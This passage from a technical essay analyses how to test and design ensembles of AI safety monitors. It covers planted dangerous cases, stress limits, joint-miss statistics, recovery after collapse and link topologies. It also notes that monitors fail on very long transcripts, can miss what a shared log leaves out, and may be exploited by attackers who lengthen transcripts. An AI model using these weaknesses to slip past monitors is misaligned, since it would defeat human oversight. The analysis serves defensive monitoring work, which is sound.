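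That is enough to compare officers, but far too few to detect a rare joint miss. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes a closer equivalent for AI, in which researchers injected ten kinds of harmful content into a safety classifier's traffic. With 300 labelled cases, the measured share of harmful content caught had a standard error of 3 to 7 percentage points. That precision would be enough to detect a collapse in the classifier's performance, but not a joint miss rate of 0.1%.

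#### How many planted cases

If the ensemble misses a share p of dangerous cases, the chance that it catches all of n independent planted cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 and says researchers should also ask how thorough the search was. To show that joint misses are below 0.1%, an operator needs about 3,000 planted cases without a joint miss. This has to be done at each level of stress, so six levels take 18,000 cases. Any joint miss raises the limit:

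| Joint misses in 3,000 planted cases | 95% upper limit on the joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.16% |
| 2 | 0.21% |
| 3 | 0.26% |

The planted cases must also differ from one another. Suppose the 3,000 cases are 100 attacks in 30 wordings each, and the correlation between misses on two wordings of the same attack is 0.5. The formula for the effective number of monitors then gives about 1.9 independent cases for each group of 30, or about 194 for the whole set. This raises the upper limit from 0.1% to roughly 1.5%.

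Even a large and varied set of planted cases gives little evidence of how monitors will handle attacks that nobody has thought of. Wu's program caught all six known failures in its test set but none of four new kinds. An operator should therefore write some planted cases after choosing the monitors and keep them out of prompt development and training.

#### Where to plant them

A planted case should enter at the start of the process. If the operator hands the monitors a finished transcript, the test skips the logging program and cannot reveal whether that program leaves out commands. It is safer to have an agent carry out the dangerous action in an isolated copy of the system and let the normal software record it. The monitors should not be able to recognise the copy, because the result would be meaningless if a monitor treated tests differently.

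The operator should record each monitor's verdict as well as the ensemble's, because under the any-flag rule four of the five monitors could stop working without changing the ensemble's result on cases that the fifth catches. Wu checked each detection rule by switching it off and confirming that the failure it was meant to catch then got through. Switching off a monitor in the same way shows whether a planted case tests that monitor.

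Most of the planted cases should be run under high stress, because most joint misses happen there. The NRC likewise warns that a design defect can go undetected through thorough testing until an unexpected external stress triggers it in several redundant parts. An older NRC document includes a recommendation to look for such defects by testing as close to accident conditions as practical, although the agency did not pursue a proposal based on it. Testing under realistic stress is easier for monitors than for reactors, because a tester can produce a 160,000-word transcript whenever one is needed.

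#### Testing together or in turn

An operator can find a shared fault sooner, with the same number of tests, by spreading the monitors' tests out instead of running them all on the same day. Suppose each of five monitors gets a full test every 30 days. If all five are tested on the same day, a shared fault that appears at a random time stays hidden for 15 days on average. If a different monitor is tested every six days, the average is three days, because any of the five tests can reveal the fault.

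Contini, Copelli and colleagues (2013), in *IEC 61508*, calculated that staggering the tests of industrial safety equipment cuts the average probability of failure by about 50% for two units and 80% for five, with common-cause failures included. The 61508 Association's *Reliability* (2024) adds the condition that when one unit fails its test, engineers should immediately test the others for the same fault. Otherwise they may repair one of five monitors and leave the other four broken.

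Staggering tests also helps if the monitors do not all fail at once. *Modeling Common Cause Failure in Dynamic PRA* (2024) points out that one shared cause can make components fail one after another. If a faulty model update reaches the monitors over several days, a staggered test may catch the fault while some monitors still work.

These benefits depend on tests that find nearly every fault. For two units without common-cause failures, Contini and colleagues found that staggering the tests reduced the average failure probability by 38% if they found every fault, 16% if they found 90% of faults and less than 2% if they found half.

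Staggered tests that give each monitor different cases also cannot show whether the monitors would miss the same cases. A test of joint misses must give every monitor the same planted cases, and monitors that influence one another must receive them at the same time. A sensible arrangement would be a short test of one monitor each day to find broken parts, and a larger test of the whole ensemble to measure joint misses.

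### Counting shared contradictions

The consistency floor, a check devised by Gorbett and colleagues, can find some shared errors even when no one knows the right answers. It uses pairs of opposite claims, exactly one of which is true. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both, they have accepted the same false claim.

In Gorbett and colleagues' example, two models judge 100 pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". Both models accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in 6 of these they also both accept the true one. The true rate of false agreement is 10%, but the check shows only that it is at least 6%. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model rejects the true claim. Without knowing the answers, nobody can distinguish these pairs from correct agreement.

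The check therefore works worst on consistent models. If two models never contradicted themselves, their floor would be zero no matter how often they were wrong together. Across four datasets, the check certified 30% to 78% of the false agreement between models' written answers, after the researchers corrected for a tendency to say yes.

To apply this to monitors, an operator could ask each one in separate sessions whether a command is authorised and whether it is unauthorised. This extends the method, because Gorbett and colleagues tested fixed claims rather than agents' actions. When two monitors accept both claims, their error could lead to a miss if the command is dangerous, but only to a false alarm if it is harmless. The count does not distinguish between these cases, and since most commands are harmless, most of the contradictions will probably involve harmless ones.

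The pairs of claims also need care, because a command may be only partly authorised. Neither claim is then quite true, and the guarantee fails. A rising count is still a useful reason to investigate, but a count of zero is no reason for reassurance.

When monitors agree, their confidence can help people choose which cases to review. Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that two models both accepted and ranked them by how uncertain the models' internal probes were. Of the most uncertain tenth, 23% were false, compared with 10% of a random selection. Mistakes that both models made confidently would still be near the bottom of the ranking.

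### Setting limits on the measured stress

The operator can also measure the stress itself. A simple program can count the words in a transcript or the cases waiting for a verdict, or calculate the share of requests that time out. These measurements don't require knowing the correct verdicts, and a weakness in the monitors cannot distort them.

The limit should be below the lowest level at which the ensemble failed its stress test. In the invented example with five unconnected monitors under a majority vote, the ensemble missed 1.25% of dangerous cases at 10,000 words and 6.5% at 20,000. An operator who can accept a 2% miss rate should set the limit at 10,000 words, because nobody has tested the lengths in between. When a transcript is longer than that, the system should hold any risky action until a person has checked it, even if no monitor flags it.

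For the connected monitors in that example, a higher limit of 20,000 words is safe only if the ensemble has never gone far beyond it. The monitors missed only 1.5% of cases at that length while the length was rising, but more than half after they had collapsed. If a batch of 80,000-word transcripts gets through by mistake, returning to 20,000 words will not restore the monitors.

Monitors may also fail under a combination of stresses when each stress is within its own limit. For example, monitors that can handle 10,000-word transcripts at a normal workload, and short transcripts at a heavy workload, may fail when long transcripts arrive at a heavy workload. The operator should either test the combination or treat it as beyond the limit.

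A stress limit protects only against stresses that someone has thought to measure. It would have suited Ariane 5, whose horizontal velocity exceeded anything the software had handled on Ariane 4, but it would not have helped with Gun's filings, where nothing unusual happened and the shared rules were wrong.

### Looking for early-warning signs

A system close to a sudden collapse often recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Eom's equation shows why. Near its resting point x, a node with strength b reduces a small disturbance d at the rate

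(3x² − b) × d.

At the threshold, x² = b/3, so the rate is zero and the node no longer recovers. The table gives the time a disturbance takes to halve when b = 2 and the threshold is 1.09. The last column gives the time that differences between five identical nodes take to halve when all five are linked with D = 1.

| Stress | Resting level | Disturbance to all nodes halves in | Differences between nodes halve in |
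|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.27 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 1.08 | 0.88 | 2.3 | 0.45 |

As stress rises from 0.5 to 1.08, the resting level falls by less than a third, but recovery from a disturbance to all the nodes takes nine times as long. Differences between nodes still disappear quickly, even near the collapse, because the links pull the nodes back together. Someone who disturbed a single node, or watched only how much the nodes differed, would therefore see most of the disturbance fade quickly and could miss the slower recovery.

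Most research on this sign has concerned systems with one or a few variables, and work on networks is more recent. *Early Warnings for Multistage Transitions in Dynamics on Networks* found in simulations that a few well-chosen nodes could give at least as good a warning as the whole network. But the best choice of nodes changed as the transition progressed, so an operator could not pick one monitor and rely on it throughout.

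Recovery can slow even when no collapse is coming. A node with b = 0 never collapses suddenly, but its recovery rate still falls to zero as the stress approaches zero, then rises again. Random variation also causes false alarms. Testing five monitors weekly, with a 5% false-alarm rate for each, would produce about 13 false alarms a year. And if the stress jumps past the threshold in an afternoon, there may be no time to notice the slowing.

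The sign also requires monitors that carry something from one case to the next, such as shared notes, because a disturbance has no lasting effect on a monitor that judges every case afresh. An operator could add a misleading note to a copy of the ensemble and count how many cases pass before its miss rate on planted cases returns to normal. A copy is safer because, near the threshold, the note itself could cause the collapse.

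No published test seems to show that this works for AI monitors, and the measurements would be noisy. With 100 planted cases a day and a 5% miss rate, monitors would miss about five cases a day on average, but chance alone would typically move that number up or down by about two. Limits on measured stress are simpler and should come first.

### Recovering from a joint failure

Once a check reveals a joint failure, the operator should stop relying on the ensemble and hold risky actions. If the last successful test was six days ago, any action the ensemble has cleared since then may be one it should have flagged. Monitors that did not share the fault should review those actions, starting with the most dangerous.

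The next step depends on whether the ensemble carries memory from one case to the next. Monitors that judge each case separately should recover as soon as the stress falls, if stress caused the failure. A broken prompt or a faulty log will still need repair. Testing the monitors with planted cases at the lower stress level can confirm the recovery.

If the ensemble shows hysteresis, easing the stress may not be enough for it to recover. De Marzo and colleagues' formula for agents that see one another's opinions illustrates the size of the effect. With a conformity strength of 2, a large group that agrees on the correct verdict keeps it until h, the agents' own preference for that verdict, falls below −0.27. After switching, the group returns to the correct verdict only when h rises above +0.27. Restoring h to 0.2, the value in the earlier example, would leave about 94% of the agents wrong.

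Restarting one monitor at a time rarely helps if it can see the others' verdicts. In a panel of five at h = 0.2, a restarted monitor that sees four wrong verdicts is correct only 4% of the time. If the operator hides those verdicts, and we treat this like seeing an even split, the monitor is correct 69% of the time. Five monitors restarted this way would have a correct majority 82% of the time. The operator should therefore clear the shared notes and earlier verdicts, restart every monitor separately, and reconnect them only after they pass the planted cases. A saved copy of the old notes may show what went wrong.

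The restart procedure is different after an overload. The five monitors, which could each handle 28 to 36 cases per minute, all stopped once arrivals rose above 140 per minute. If the operator restarts them one at a time, strongest first, arrivals must fall to 36 per minute and can then rise to 68, 96, 120 and 140 as the other four return. If the operator starts all five before letting any cases in, they can handle 140 per minute immediately, although a lower rate would be wise while they clear the backlog.

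This advice on restarting is inferred from opinion experiments, calculations and ordinary computer systems. No published experiment seems to have made connected AI monitors fail together and then compared ways of restoring them. An operator can run that comparison before an emergency by raising the stress on a copy of the ensemble until the copy fails, then trying each kind of restart.

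## Changing the monitors, their evidence and their connections

If an ensemble fails too often, its operator can change the monitors, the evidence they read or how they influence one another. The table compares the main options for ensembles in which a flag from any one monitor stops an action. "Average misses" means the miss rate of a typical monitor.

| Change | Average misses | Joint misses | False alarms | Cost |
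|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add copies of a monitor | No change | Slightly fewer | Slightly more | One more check per copy |
| Mix model families | More if the new models are weaker | Fewer if they are about as good | Depends on the new models | Little beyond testing |
| Improve one monitor | Fewer | Fewer, down to the floor set by shared faults | Same or fewer | Low for a better prompt, higher for a better model |
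| Use different evidence | Often more, if each monitor sees less | Far fewer if a shared record is at fault | More if the records disagree | Collecting a second record |
| Add a fixed rule that can stop an action | No change | Fewer among the cases it covers | More if the rule is broad | Almost nothing per case, once written |
| Add a human | Little change | Fewer if the person sees unflagged actions | Slightly more | The highest |
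| Choose different thresholds | More at moderate stress | Fewer at high stress | Little change | A stress test for each candidate |
| Weaken or localise links | More for monitors that relied on help | Fewer if the links were spreading mistakes | Often fewer | Saves messages |

### Copies and model families

Adding copies of the same monitor helps least, because the copies mostly repeat the original's mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* put the same questions to one judge several times. The correlation between the copies' errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for one family of models and 0.66 to 0.71 for another. Using five copies of the smallest judge instead of one raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

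The paper predicts the value of copies by assuming that difficulty follows a beta distribution. For a monitor with miss rate m and a correlation of ρ between copies, let s = 1/ρ − 1. The chance that all K copies miss is then

m × (ms + 1)/(s + 1) × (ms + 2)/(s + 2) × … × (ms + K − 1)/(s + K − 1).

If five copies of a monitor each miss 5% of dangerous cases, all five would miss the same 4.5% of them when ρ is 0.95, and the same 2.4% when ρ is 0.7. The paper's predictions for majority votes were typically within one percentage point of the results, while predictions that assumed independence were typically off by eight or nine points.

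Copies make verdicts steadier. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, separates the random variation in a judge's scores from its lasting biases. Averaging twelve judges' scores cuts the random variation to 29% of a single judge's. But if their biases have a correlation of 0.9, the twelve remove bias only as well as 1.1 independent judges would. An operator who sees the scores settle could easily mistake steadiness for accuracy.

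Mixing model families usually works better than using copies of one model, although pairing families only slightly reduced shared mistakes in tests by Gorbett and colleagues. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of how agents handle risk, compared all ten possible trios of its five judges. The two most accurate trios each combined models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The trio chosen for the benchmark was right 74.7% of the time, compared with 76.5% for all five judges. This is weak evidence for mixing families, because one of the lower-ranked trios included the much older GPT-4o, which may be a worse judge.

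Large panels are rarely worth the cost of running the extra judges. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that two judges were enough to reduce bias and that using more than three brought only a small further benefit. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found a negligible benefit from using more than five.

### Does diversity cost accuracy?

A common objection to diverse ensembles is that the operator has to accept weaker monitors to get them, which can raise total misses. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) supports this objection. Jha tested 24 open models with nine different training origins on detecting deliberately flawed code. Partners of different origin detected no more than equally skilled partners of the same origin. When Jha chose panels on one set of cases and tested them on another, none beat the best single monitor, and panels chosen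 purely for disagreement did barely better than chance.

Jha argues that good monitors agree because they catch the same dangerous cases, while weak ones disagree because they make different mistakes. Choosing monitors for low agreement therefore tends to favor weak ones. Rewording one model's prompt changed its detection score more than threefold, so Jha advises improving the prompt before adding another model family.

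These results come from one kind of task and fairly small models. Jha also reports an earlier study by Koran and colleagues that used a different baseline, a single stronger model at about the same cost. Almost 95% of varied five-monitor panels beat it. Several cheap monitors may therefore be better value than one expensive monitor, even if they don't beat the best monitor the operator could have chosen.

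Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, found the same difficulty with votes. On three sets of questions, the majority vote of three models was more accurate than the best of the three in 9.95%, 4.68% and 0.61% of trios. In every trio, at least one of the other models correctly answered some question that the best one got wrong, but the majority often outvoted the only model that was right.

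A simple formula shows when weaker partners hurt a majority of three. Let D be the average share of cases that a pair both miss, and F the share that all three miss. Adding up the three pairs counts a case once if exactly two monitors miss it, but three times if all three do. The majority therefore misses

3D − 2F.

Suppose the best of three monitors misses 5% of cases, the other two each miss 20%, and their misses are independent. Both monitors in a pair miss 1%, 1% or 4% of cases, depending on the pair, and all three miss 0.2%. A majority vote therefore misses 6% − 2 × 0.2% = 5.6%, which is more than the best monitor misses alone. If the other two each miss 15%, the majority misses 3.5%. Adding them stops helping when they each miss about 19%, or at a lower rate if they also tend to miss the same cases as each other.

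Under the any-flag rule, another monitor can never increase joint misses unless the operator changes the cut-offs. But it adds false alarms, and an operator who cannot accept more of them has to make every monitor slower to flag. To see what this costs, assume that each monitor's suspicion scores are normally distributed, with the same spread for harmless and dangerous actions but a higher average for dangerous ones. The first monitor misses 5% of dangerous cases with 1% false alarms. Adding a second monitor while keeping the total at about 1% leaves each with 0.5%, which raises the first monitor's own misses to 8.1%. If the two miss independently, the results are:

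| The second monitor alone, at 1% false alarms | Both miss, at 1% false alarms in total |
|---|---|
| misses 5% | 0.7% |
| misses 50% | 4.9% |
| misses 80% | 7.0% |

So the objection holds for a second monitor that catches fewer than half of dangerous cases, but not for one nearly as good as the first. Allowing the weaker monitor a smaller share of the false alarms would limit the damage.

If the operator can improve only one monitor, the right choice depends on how the monitors' flags are combined. Under the any-flag rule with independent misses, halving any monitor's miss rate halves the joint miss rate, so the operator should improve whichever monitor is easiest to improve. Under a majority vote, improving the weakest monitor can reduce misses more than improving the best one. For example, three independent monitors with miss rates of 5%, 10% and 20% together miss 3.3% under this rule.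 Halving the best monitor's miss rate lowers this to 2.65%, while halving the weakest monitor's miss rate lowers it to 1.9%.

### Different evidence

Zanolini found that monitors reading the same source tended to be wrong together, so an operator should count approvals by source. Three approvals from monitors that read one log would then count as one.

Monitors built on different kinds of model can still make the same mistakes if they read the same text. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models judged 84 items that another type of model had misjudged with high confidence when checking text against a written criterion. Of their 252 verdicts, 218 repeated the mistake, compared with about 121 expected if their errors had been independent. Some of these apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels, but the human raters had agreed unanimously on others.

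A weak monitor can be worth adding if it reads separate evidence. Suppose that a command log leaves out 0.5% of dangerous commands. Monitors that read only this log will together miss at least that 0.5%, however many there are and however accurate they are. A separate record of file changes shows traces of only 80% of dangerous commands, and the monitor that reads it misses 5% of those. That monitor misses 24% of dangerous commands overall, far more than a monitor that misses 5%. But if the two records leave things out independently, adding it lowers the minimum combined miss rate from 0.5% to 0.12%.

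This works only if the two records come from separate sources. They may also disagree for harmless reasons, such as one updating later than the other, and this can cause false alarms.

### Fixed rules, people and different thresholds

A fixed rule, such as one that blocks any command that deletes backups, has different weaknesses from a language model. It isn't affected by arguments in a transcript or by the transcript's length, but it catches only what someone thought to write down. If a rule covers 30% of dangerous cases and the monitors perform equally well on those cases and the rest, adding the rule cuts joint misses by 30%. The rule should be able to stop an action by itself, because if it were only one vote among six, the monitors it is meant to back up could outvote it.

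How much a human reviewer helps depends on which actions they see. Someone who reviews only flagged actions can remove false alarms but cannot catch anything the monitors missed, and may approve something the monitors caught. To reduce joint misses, the reviewer has to look at unflagged actions, and there are usually far too many to check them all. With 10,000 actions a day and two minutes for each, reviewing all of them takes 333 hours, while reviewing the riskiest 1% takes a little over three. The operator could choose that 1% by measured stress and by how much harm an action could do, since the monitors' own scores may be wrong. Even then, people can miss the same cases as the monitors, as Anthropic's testers mostly did.

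Choosing monitors with different thresholds also helps mainly under the any-flag rule. For example, if five monitors stop working at 20,000, 40,000, 80,000, 160,000 and 320,000 words, at least one still works until 320,000 words, whereas five that all stop at 80,000 leave none working beyond that length.

| The action stops if | Identical thresholds: works up to | Different thresholds: works up to |
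|---|---|---|
| any monitor flags it | 80,000 words | 320,000 words |
| a majority flags it | 80,000 words | 80,000 words |
| every monitor flags it | 80,000 words | 20,000 words |

Using varied monitors raises the average miss rate at moderate lengths. At 50,000 words, two of the varied monitors have stopped working, while all the identical ones still work. The operator also has to stress-test each candidate to find its threshold.

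### Splitting the ensemble into blocks

In Eom's locally rewired network, the densely rewired quarter collapsed by itself, which suggests dividing an ensemble into separate blocks. The five nodes from the earlier example have strengths of 0.3, 0.9, 1.5, 2.1 and 2.7. If the two weakest form one block and the three strongest another, with every node linked to the others in its block at D = 1 and no links between the blocks, the weak block collapses at a stress of about 0.19 and the strong one at about 1.13.

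| The group works as long as | No links | Two blocks | All linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least one node is active | 1.71 | 1.13 | 0.705 |
| at least three are active | 0.707 | 1.13 | 0.705 |
| all five are active | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.705 |

The weak nodes fail much sooner than when everything was linked, because the strong nodes no longer support them, but the strong nodes no longer fail along with them. The blocks are the best of the three arrangements for a majority vote, but only because the strong block happens to contain a majority of the nodes.

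The choice of members matters at least as much as the number of blocks. If the first block has members with strengths 0.3, 1.5 and 2.7, and the second has members with strengths 0.9 and 2.1, the blocks collapse at stresses of 0.76 and 0.74. Although no links connect the blocks, they fail almost together because they are about equally strong.

These numbers come from Eom's equation, and nobody has shown that monitors support one another in this way. Separating monitors also does not fix a fault they share, such as an incomplete log. An operator should therefore check for shared faults first, and then measure whether the links help the weaker monitors before cutting any links.

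### How many links, and in what pattern

Most other work on connections looks at how one agent's mistake spreads. In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) made one of six GPT-3.5 agents give a wrong answer and measured how often the group's final answer became wrong. A fully connected group was the most vulnerable, and a chain reduced the effect by up to 19%. But when they gave one agent the right answer to a question the group had got wrong, the chain was also the least likely to pass it on. Groups with a moderate number of links were the most accurate. GPT-3.5 is several years old, so the best number of links could be different for newer models.

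*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* turns the same conflict into two conditions. The first is that each agent needs enough neighbours for a majority of their opinions to be reliable. If every opinion is independently right 65% of the time, an agent needs 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time. The second is that mistakes must die out. If a mistaken agent has k neighbours, reaches each with strength τ, and a neighbour it reaches believes it with probability q, a new mistake fades only when

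qτk < 1.

In the paper's example, τ is 0.12. If q is 1/3, mistakes fade with fewer than 25 neighbours, so any number from 16 to 24 meets both conditions. If q is 2/3, they fade only with 12 or fewer, so no number meets both.

The first condition assumes that the opinions are independent. When monitors share mistakes, each extra neighbour adds less information, but a mistake can still spread along each extra link. This is a reason to use fewer links than the formula suggests.

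The paper also tested six copies of the model Grok 4.3, one of which gave a false answer. On average, the false answer convinced 0.67 neighbours when each agent had two, 1.33 when it had four and 1.67 when it had five. The share was always one third because the prompt stated how reliable each source was and the model always followed the more reliable one. The experiment therefore mainly confirms that, when the share is fixed, the number convinced rises in proportion to the number of neighbours. A more useful result is that extra links do not make it easier for a mistake to start spreading if each agent's total influence is fixed and divided among its neighbours. An operator could come close to this by limiting how much any one monitor's note can change another's score.

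A monitor that summarises the case for all the others is also a risk, because it acts as a hub. In *From Spark to Fire*, errors quickly reached most agents in networks with many links or a central agent, and built up more slowly in decentralised ones.

No pattern of links is always safest, even when the number of links is fixed. Blume, Easley and colleagues (2011), in *Which Networks Are Least Susceptible to Cascading Failures?*, studied networks in which some nodes fail by themselves and others fail once enough of their neighbours have. Here, a node's threshold is the number of failed neighbours that causes it to fail, rather than a level of stress. They compared tightly knit groups, in which every node links to every other, with trees, in which a node's neighbours are connected only through that node.

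With two links per node, the tightly knit group is a triangle and the tree is an endless chain. Suppose that 5% of nodes fail by themselves. The chance that any given node eventually fails is then:

| How the other nodes respond | Triangle | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% fail after one failed neighbour, 45% never fail | 9.9% | 14.5% |
| 10% fail after one failed neighbour, 85% only after two | 7.0% | 6.3% |

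The triangle is safer in the first row because a failure can't spread beyond three nodes, whereas in a chain it can travel a long way. The chain is safer in the second row, where most nodes fail only if both neighbours do, because a node's two neighbours fail independently. In a triangle, those neighbours are linked and can bring each other down. Blume and colleagues proved that with two links per node, one of these two patterns is always best. With three links per node, a network that is neither a tightly knit group nor a tree can be best.

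To apply this to monitors, an operator would need to know how many other monitors must be wrong to change each monitor's verdict. The operator could measure this by showing each monitor invented verdicts, as in the stress test. If one wrong monitor is often enough, small closed groups are safer. If it usually takes two, the operator should avoid links between a monitor's neighbours.

An option that takes fewer resources is to make each monitor record a verdict before it sees any others, and to count an initial flag even if the monitor later withdraws it. Under the any-flag rule, discussion can then add flags but can't remove any, even false alarms.

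### A worked decision

An operator runs five monitors, and any flag stops an action. Each monitor costs one unit per case, and the budget is seven units, so there are two left to spend. The operator is considering three changes:

- **Copies:** add one copy each of two existing monitors, at one unit each.
- **A stronger monitor:** replace one monitor with a better one that costs three units.
- **A second log:** pay two units to collect a separate log, and have two of the five monitors read it instead of the first.

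All the figures here are invented, and they rest on these assumptions:

1. Each log leaves out 0.5% of dangerous commands, whatever the stress, and the two logs do so independently. Every monitor that reads a log misses what it leaves out.
2. When the log is complete, an existing monitor misses 4.5% of dangerous cases at ordinary transcript lengths and 60% at very long ones. The stronger monitor misses 2% and 10%.
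3. At a given length, different monitors miss independently. Copies of the same monitor have an error correlation of 0.7.
4. Each monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, independently except for the copies.
5. The monitors do not see one another's verdicts.

At high stress, all five current monitors miss a case with probability 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.6⁵, or 8.2%. With the stronger monitor, this becomes 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.6⁴ × 0.1, or 1.8%. A copy misses 88% of the cases that its original misses, so the two copies multiply 0.6⁵ by only 0.88². With two logs, the operator multiplies the chance that all three readers of the first log miss by the chance that both readers of the second do:

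(0.005 + 0.995 × 0.6³) × (0.005 + 0.995 × 0.6²) = 0.22 × 0.363 = 8.0%.

| | Joint misses, ordinary stress | Joint misses, high stress | Joint misses, if 5% of dangerous cases come at high stress | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current ensemble | 0.50% | 8.2% | 0.89% | 4.9% |
| Copies | 0.50% | 6.5% | 0.80% | 5.5% |
| Stronger monitor | 0.50% | 1.8% | 0.56% | 4.9% |
| Second log | 0.004% | 8.0% | 0.40% | 4.9% |

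The copies are a poor choice under both conditions. The second log is better than the stronger monitor if fewer than about 7% of dangerous cases come in very long transcripts, and the stronger monitor is better otherwise. An attacker who can make a transcript long will do so every time, so an operator who expects attackers should use the high-stress column and choose the stronger monitor. If the system already holds risky actions in very long transcripts until a person has checked them, the ordinary column matters more, and the second log is the better choice.

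The benefit of the second log depends heavily on the first assumption. If one in ten omissions affected both logs, joint misses at ordinary stress would be about 0.05% instead of 0.004%. That is still a tenth of the current rate, but if both logs came from the same faulty program, the second would be worthless. The benefit also depends on the rule for combining the monitors' outputs. Under a majority vote, adding the second log would raise joint misses at ordinary stress from 0.58% to 0.65%, because the three monitors still reading the first log can outvote the other two.

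The operator can also afford both good changes by giving up two monitors. One stronger monitor reading the second log and two existing monitors reading the first cost seven units. Together they miss 0.02% of dangerous cases at ordinary stress and 3.8% at high stress, or 0.21% overall if 5% of dangerous cases come at high stress. They raise false alarms on only 3.0% of harmless actions. With these numbers, this set of three is a better choice than any of the larger ensembles when between about 0.3% and 19% of dangerous cases come at high stress.
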